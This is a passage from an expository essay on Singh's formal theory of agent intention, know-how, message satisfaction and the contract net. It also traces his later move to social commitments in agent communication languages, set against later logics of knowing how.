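| --- | --- |
| A strategy for crossing | He knows how to swim across but isn't trying to, so he stays on the bank |
| A strategy that is sure to bring about p | His strategy is only to reach an island halfway, and he stops there |
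| Know-how for the strategy | He is set on swimming, but the only way he knows how to cross is by the bridge |
| Acting on the strategy | He intends to swim and knows how, but walks away from the bank |
| Persistence | He changes his mind halfway and turns back |

The bridge case also shows why the original intuition was too simple. The man intends to be on the far side, and he knows how to get there, yet he may fail because his strategy is to swim. If his strategy were just do(on the far side), his know-how would be enough for him to succeed.

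### Success by persistence

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990) had already given a success theorem. As Singh describes it, an agent that pursues a goal fanatically will achieve it even without knowing how, provided that it can correctly identify the intended condition. Singh objected that "fanaticism is no cure for incompetence".

Rao and Georgeff proved a similar result, in which success follows from assumptions about the agent's intentions and beliefs. They assume that agents eventually give up every intention, which they call "no infinite deferral" and compare to one of Cohen and Levesque's assumptions. Suppose a blindly committed controller intends that the fog lift. It gives up this intention only when it believes that the fog has lifted, so it must eventually believe this. If its beliefs are always true, the fog lifts, whether or not the controller has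 done anything to lift it.

Singh said this reasoning was backwards, because a change in an agent's internal state can't force events outside it. Rao and Georgeff themselves noted that their first theorems hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, and so aren't as useful as one would like. They added a theorem about an agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its relevant beliefs while doing so, but this theorem still assumes that intentions end.

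In Singh's theory, an intention ends because the agent succeeds. If an agent meets the theorem's conditions and drops intentions once it achieves them, it will eventually achieve a given intention and drop it. This is a better order of explanation, but the example of the man waiting on the riverbank shows that a success theorem still needs something to prevent endless delay. The rival theories limit how long an intention can last, which doesn't help the agent achieve it. A rule about shortest trees would instead limit which actions the agent can choose.

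Singh discovered late in his work that the philosophers Graham Oddie and Pavel Tichý had also proved that ability and a steadfast intention together lead to performance. They define ability partly by what a steadfast intention would be enough to achieve, so their theorem follows more directly from the definition than Singh's does.

### When no action is certain

Singh knows how to drive to work, but his car may break down or a bridge may collapse. If a model includes even one scenario where such a failure stops him from arriving, then under his definition he doesn't know how to drive to work in that model. In *Combining Intentions and Know-How* he concedes that the definition may be too strong for real life, where no action is certain to succeed. He suggests using only "normal" models, which leave out such failures.

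Deciding what is normal raises two problems that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969. The qualification problem is to say when an agent can perform an action, and the ramification problem is to say what effects the action will have. Singh doesn't address either, so the theorem's guarantee is only as reliable as the designer's judgement about what to leave out. If the bridge collapses, the model was wrong even though the proof was sound. Singh's definition of intention had a similar weakness in the bomber's case.

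In the survey, Singh calls for a probabilistic account of know-how, which would treat reliability more realistically. *A Probabilistic Approach to Knowing How Logics* appeared at a major conference on knowledge representation in 2025, and *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (2026) cites it.

### Later logics of knowing how

Yanjing Wang proposed a much smaller logic for a single agent in *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015). Its central formula, Kh(q, p), means that the agent knows how to achieve p given q. It is true if a single sequence of actions leads to p from every situation where q holds. The sequence must also be strongly executable, meaning that however the earlier actions turn out, the agent can perform the next one.

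Wang and Singh agree that the agent needs a particular course of action that it knows to be good. In *Beyond knowing that* (2016), Wang credits Andreas Herzig with the point that simply combining know-that and ability doesn't produce a natural notion of knowing how. The agent at the safe with a lockout illustrates this, since it can open the safe and knows that it can, but doesn't know how.

Singh and Wang differ on what counts as a course of action. Singh's agent can look at the result of one action before choosing the next, while Wang's follows a fixed sequence. In Singh's example with moments t0, t1 and t2, the agent does a once or twice, depending on the result of the first a. If a second a could undo p after the first had achieved it, the fixed sequence "a, then a" would fail, so Wang's agent would not know how to achieve p, though Singh's still would.

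With Wang's precondition q, one can also say that Singh knows how to drive to work given that the car runs and the bridge stands. These assumptions then appear in the formula, where a reader can check them, whereas in Singh's logic whoever builds the model must supply them.

The smaller language is also easier to compute with. *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) shows that deciding whether a formula of Wang's logic can be true is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. In *Conclusions and Future Work*, the last chapter of his book, Singh had listed algorithms for this task as major work still to be done. But his language also covers time, intentions and several agents, so the result doesn't carry over to it.

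Singh's survey had also left the know-how of groups for further work. Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao give axioms for it in *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017). One axiom concerns two groups with no members in common. If the first knows how to ensure that p leads to q, and the second knows how to achieve p, then together they know how to achieve q. For example, one controller may know how to ensure that a plane lands if the runway is clear, and another may know how to clear the runway.

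This later work seems to have developed largely apart from Singh's. Wang traces the study of knowledge and ability in artificial intelligence to McCarthy and Moore. *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) cites Wang, Naumov and Tao, but not Singh.

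## When is a message satisfied, and why did Singh turn from intentions to social commitments?

The success theorem concerns an agent that follows its own strategy. At the airport, though, agents act largely on one another's requests, offers and prohibitions. In *Communications*, the sixth chapter of his book, Singh uses intention and know-how to define when such messages succeed.

Singh starts from speech act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treated utterances as actions. An official marries two people by saying "I declare you man and wife." Each speech act has a force and a proposition. "Shut the door" and "I will shut the door" have the same proposition, that the door is shut, but the first is an order and the second a promise.

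Most earlier work on speech acts in artificial intelligence tried to identify which act a speaker had performed. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, although it looks like a question. Singh saw little use for this between programs, because a designer can label every message with its force. But the label doesn't specify what has to happen afterwards. Singh therefore took the meaning of a message to be its condition of satisfaction, which he distinguished from the condition for having sent it. For example, a speaker can give an order that nobody can obey, but no scenario satisfies that order.

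### Whole-hearted satisfaction

The philosopher C. L. Hamblin had distinguished two ways of satisfying an order. Suppose someone ignores an order to shut a door, and a draught shuts it. The order is satisfied "extensionally", because the door is shut, but not "whole-heartedly", because that excludes accidental success. Singh extended whole-hearted satisfaction to other kinds of message and defined it through intentions and know-how.

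| Kind of message | Example | When a scenario satisfies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assertive | The door is shut | p is true when the speaker finishes |
| Directive | Shut the door | p comes about, and from the end of the message until then the hearer intends p and knows how to achieve it |
| Commissive | I will shut the door | p comes about, and from the end of the message until then the speaker intends p and knows how to achieve it |
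| Permissive | You may let the door be open | at some point the hearer does something that could leave it unable to prevent p |
| Prohibitive | You may not let the door be open | the hearer never takes that risk, and p never comes about |
| Declarative | I name this door the Golden Gate | p first becomes true as the speaker finishes, and while speaking the speaker intends p and knows how to bring it about |

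A question counts as a directive to give a true answer.

The definition for directives doesn't require the hearer to cause p. If a draught shuts the door while a willing hearer is walking over to shut it, the order to shut it is still whole-heartedly satisfied. Singh accepted this because he didn't want to settle when an agent counts as having performed a long action. His broad definitions of intention and know-how also cover inevitable events. A hearer who knows that the sun will rise tomorrow, and can recognise when it has, whole-heartedly satisfies an order to let it rise. But the definition is very strict about timing. The hearer must have the intention and know-how as soon as the message ends, so one who takes a minute to decide before obeying doesn't qualify.

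In Singh's theory, a hearer can violate a prohibition just by taking a risk, whereas other theorists usually treated a prohibition as an order that something not happen. If a breeze through an open window could blow the door open, a hearer who is forbidden to let the door be open has to latch it before opening the window. A hearer who is permitted to let the door be open can leave it unlatched.

To "prevent" p here means to know how to reach a state after which p can never occur. Singh concedes that this definition may be too strong. The second controller can keep other planes off Runway B all day by refusing each request, but may have no way to make it permanently impossible to assign one there. If so, the controller violates the prohibition under this definition.

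Singh suggests calling a scenario correct if it satisfies every message sent on it. A designer then tries to build agents that produce only correct scenarios. This works badly for permissions, because a scenario satisfies a permission only if the hearer uses it. If a controller separately permits a pilot to use Runway A and to use Runway B, the scenario is incorrect unless the pilot uses both permissions.

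The chapter also gives nine sample rules for when agents should send messages, though Singh doesn't expect every system to adopt them all. For example, an agent should intend whatever it orders, and should do a job itself if it knows how and isn't too busy. It shouldn't order one agent to bring about a condition that it forbids another to allow, but it may permit one agent to do what it forbids another to do. On a power network, a controller might tell one agent to keep a voltage below 440 volts and permit a second to let it rise, so that the second can increase a current without having to limit the voltage.

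### The contract net

The chapter's main worked example is the contract net, a work-sharing protocol that Davis and Smith described in 1983. A manager that can't do a task alone announces it, collects bids and picks a contractor, which does the work and reports back.

| Message | Kind | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call for bids | directive from the manager | If you are willing and able to do the task, send me a bid |
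| Bid | commissive from the contractor | If you have assigned me the task, I will send you the result |
| Assignment | directive from the manager | Send me the result |
| Result | assertive from the contractor | The result is such and such |

Singh nests these messages inside one another. The formula for the assignment contains the result message, the formula for the bid contains the assignment, and the formula for the call contains the bid.

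The protocol assumes that at least one agent is willing and able to do the task and bids for it, and that the manager finds at least one bidder acceptable. If the agents then satisfy every message, the call produces a bid, the manager assigns the task, and the contractor sends a result. The result is correct because an assertion is satisfied only if it is true. Singh also assumes that the agents have sound methods for deciding when to bid and whom to choose. He adds that an agent shouldn't bid for two tasks that it can't do together, such as going north and going south.

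The formula for the bid has a flaw. Singh writes the promise with the ordinary logical "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. Before the manager assigns the task, "if you have assigned me the task, I will send you the result" is already true, so the contractor satisfies its bid just by making it. It could then ignore the assignment without breaking its promise. The scenario would still be incorrect, because the assignment would go unsatisfied, but the bid would not have bound the contractor. Singh clearly meant the bid to do more, since his prose requires the promised condition to hold after the order.

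Under a rule Singh calls Prior Commitment, an agent should issue an order only after the receiver has promised to obey it. For example, a customer should request a loan only from a bank that has already approved a line of credit. Singh's main argument for the rule is based on the contract net, in which agents bid for a task before a manager assigns it. Without bids, a manager that knows little about the other agents would have to assign the task to all of them to be sure of reaching the right one. Singh also thought promises were easier to enforce than orders because keeping a promise depends largely on the agent that made it.

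Taken literally, the rule forbids the first step of the contract net, because the call for bids is a directive that no agent has promised to answer. A designer who controls all the agents can solve this by building in a willingness to cooperate, but that is much harder when the agents belong to different owners.

### Groups and their members

Singh mentions another approach in the book, in which a designer could treat promises as creating commitments that are later enforced, but he doesn't develop the idea. In *Conclusions and Future Work*, he leaves open how the meaning of messages should interact with the structure of groups.

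Before the book appeared, Singh (1990), in *Group Intentions*, criticised two theories of group intention, one by Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner and the other by Cohen and Levesque. Both require mutual belief, meaning that every member believes that they all have the intention, believes that every member believes this, and so on without end. But an army can intend to win even if it includes pacifists and enemy spies. The crew that builds the walls of a house may leave for another job without caring about the roof, although the team as a whole intends to add one. Mutual belief is also impossible to establish over unreliable channels.

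One of Singh's objections was that, for a group with one member, the theories turn the group's intention into an endless series of beliefs about the member's intention, when it should simply be the member's intention. He instead defined a group's intentions by its members' strategies and how the members interact.

In *Social and psychological commitments in multiagent systems* (1991), Singh distinguished psychological commitment, which is internal to an agent, from social commitment, which is external. He argued that AI theorists had often ignored the social kind. He therefore already had the main idea of his later work when he published a book based on intentions in 1994.

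In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a later history of social commitments, Singh says the idea came partly from thinking about standard procedures in organisations. A nurse who gives a collapsed patient the prescribed drug has acted correctly even if the patient dies, because the nurse's commitment to the organisation was to follow the procedure. Singh recalls that AI researchers resisted the idea at first.

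### Why private intentions make a poor standard

By the late 1990s, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) was developing a standard language for messages between agents. FIPA defined messages by the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved, an approach it took from a system for conversations between people and computers.

Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected that nobody could check whether a program complied with such a standard. Suppose a program may say "Runway B is free" only if it believes this. If the runway is occupied, an outsider can see that the statement was false, but not whether the program believed it and so followed the rule. Reading the program's code may not settle the question either, because Singh held that existing theories couldn't determine a unique set of beliefs and intentions for an agent, even for someone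 who knew exactly how it worked.

This argument also counts against whole-hearted satisfaction. A program need not store the strategy that a designer ascribes to it, so two companies could ascribe different strategies to the same program and disagree about whether it had satisfied an order. Singh wrote that whole-hearted satisfaction "involved a public stance" but lacked a social perspective.

He also objected on philosophical grounds, because communication is public. At an auction, raising a hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder intended.

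Mental conditions can also exclude useful messages. In his lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2018) notes that FIPA lets an agent inform another of something only if it believes the other doesn't already know. A pilot who repeats a clearance so that the controller can check it would break this rule.

### Social commitments

Singh instead defined messages by the commitments they create between agents. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) writes a social commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x is committed to the creditor y to bring about the condition p. G is the context, a group that contains both agents and can settle their disputes. For example, when a seller on eBay commits to shipping goods to a buyer, eBay is the context and may penalise the seller for not shipping.

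There are six operations on commitments. They would apply to the contract net as follows.

| Operation | Effect | In the contract net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create | brings a commitment into force | the contractor bids |
| Discharge | satisfies it | the contractor delivers the result |
| Cancel | revokes it, subject to the group's rules | the contractor withdraws |
| Release | frees the debtor | the manager no longer needs the result |
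| Delegate | gives it a new debtor | another contractor takes over |
| Assign | gives it a new creditor | the contractor now owes the result to another manager |

In his later work Singh makes commitments conditional by default, so a bid becomes:

C(contractor, manager, task assigned, result delivered)

The third place now holds the condition, and the group is left implicit. Once the manager assigns the task, the contractor owes the result unconditionally. An observer can see whether it delivers without knowing what it intends. The change also fixes a problem in the book's version of the bid, where the ordinary logical "if" meant that the contractor had already kept its promise as long as the manager hadn't assigned the task. The contractor now has a standing commitment until the task is assigned.

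Commitments also remove the difficulty with the Prior Commitment rule. An agent that takes on a role in a group acquires the commitments that go with it. If one of these is to answer calls for bids, the agent is already committed to answering the manager's first message.

Yolum and Singh used commitments to specify whole protocols, instead of a fixed sequence of messages. Suppose a contractor already has the answer and sends it immediately after receiving the call for bids. This would be an error under a fixed sequence, but the manager has what it wanted and nobody has broken a commitment.

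However, checking compliance in practice requires deadlines. If the contractor has promised only that the result will arrive eventually, nobody can ever establish that it has broken its promise, because the result may still come later. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, counts a buyer as violating a commitment to pay if it never pays, but no one can observe that it never pays. The example of the man on the riverbank, who could put off his swim forever, showed a similar gap in the success theorem.

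The logic in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* also reintroduces the side-effect problem. An agent is committed to whatever holds on every course of events in a certain set, so it is committed to every logical consequence of its commitments. If it makes incompatible promises to the same creditor in the same group, the set is empty and the agent is committed to everything.

### Replies from the mental side

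Defenders of mental-state definitions can answer part of Singh's objection by specifying what beliefs and intentions are. In AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents, beliefs and intentions are explicit parts of a running program, so precise rules can specify how each message changes them. An inspector can look up what an agent believes. But this requires access to the program, which a competitor is unlikely to grant, and it requires every company to build its agents the same way.

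Cristiano Castelfranchi, an early supporter of social commitments, thought they still depend on what the agents believe and want. He required the creditor to have the promised condition as a goal and to accept the commitment. Otherwise, he worried, an agent could make a threat by committing itself to harm someone. Singh replied that a merchant's offer is binding while the customer is still deciding, and that a creditor can always release the debtor from an unwanted commitment. Singh's view fits the contract net better, since a bid has to bind the contractor before the manager chooses. Neither refusing a commitment nor releasing the debtor makes anyone safer from a threat, so this part of the dispute is mostly about how to use the word "commitment".

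By 2013 many specialists had accepted the social approach. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013) agreed that the meaning of messages in open systems must rest on social concepts. Singh was one of the nine authors and two others had worked with him at NC State, so this agreement was not independent. Within the group, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis still argued that commitment alone isn't enough to define what messages mean.

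### What Singh kept and what he gave up

Singh's social semantics still includes intentions, but treats them as something agents publicly claim to have. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a speaker implicitly claims to be telling the truth, to be sincere and to be justified in speaking. Singh turns each claim into a commitment. A contractor that promises a result commits to delivering it and to intending to deliver it. It also commits to the group that it is able to deliver it. Others may challenge the claim about intention, but Singh concedes that they can't reliably check it in an open system, so he leaves it out of the tests for compliance.

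The formal language no longer includes know-how. It has symbols for belief, intention and commitment, but none for strategies. The contractor's claim that it can deliver becomes a claim that, if it promises a result, that result will come about. The new claim doesn't distinguish competence from luck, which whole-hearted satisfaction was meant to do.

Singh had more trouble with requests. In his table of definitions, a request commits the hearer to carrying it out, but in his prose he writes that the sender merely expects the hearer to commit. Under the table's definition, anyone could bind a stranger just by asking. In his later history, Singh avoids this problem by holding that an agent becomes committed only through its own communications, including earlier ones that give force to what another agent says now.

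Singh also eventually gave up the search for a general-purpose message language and concluded that each community has to decide what its own messages mean. For example, a stockbroker's price quote only reports the last price at which a stock traded, while a merchant's quote can be an offer to sell.

Intention and know-how remain useful to people who build agents. Singh accepts that a debtor is more likely to keep a commitment if it has a matching goal and is competent enough, which is close to the success theorem. But an agent can also keep its commitments without matching intentions. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats, expecting some passengers not to turn up. The airline is committed to every ticket holder but can't have the goal of boarding them all. If everyone who turns up gets a seat, it has broken none of its social commitments,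 even though it hasn't whole-heartedly satisfied all of its promises by the book's definition.
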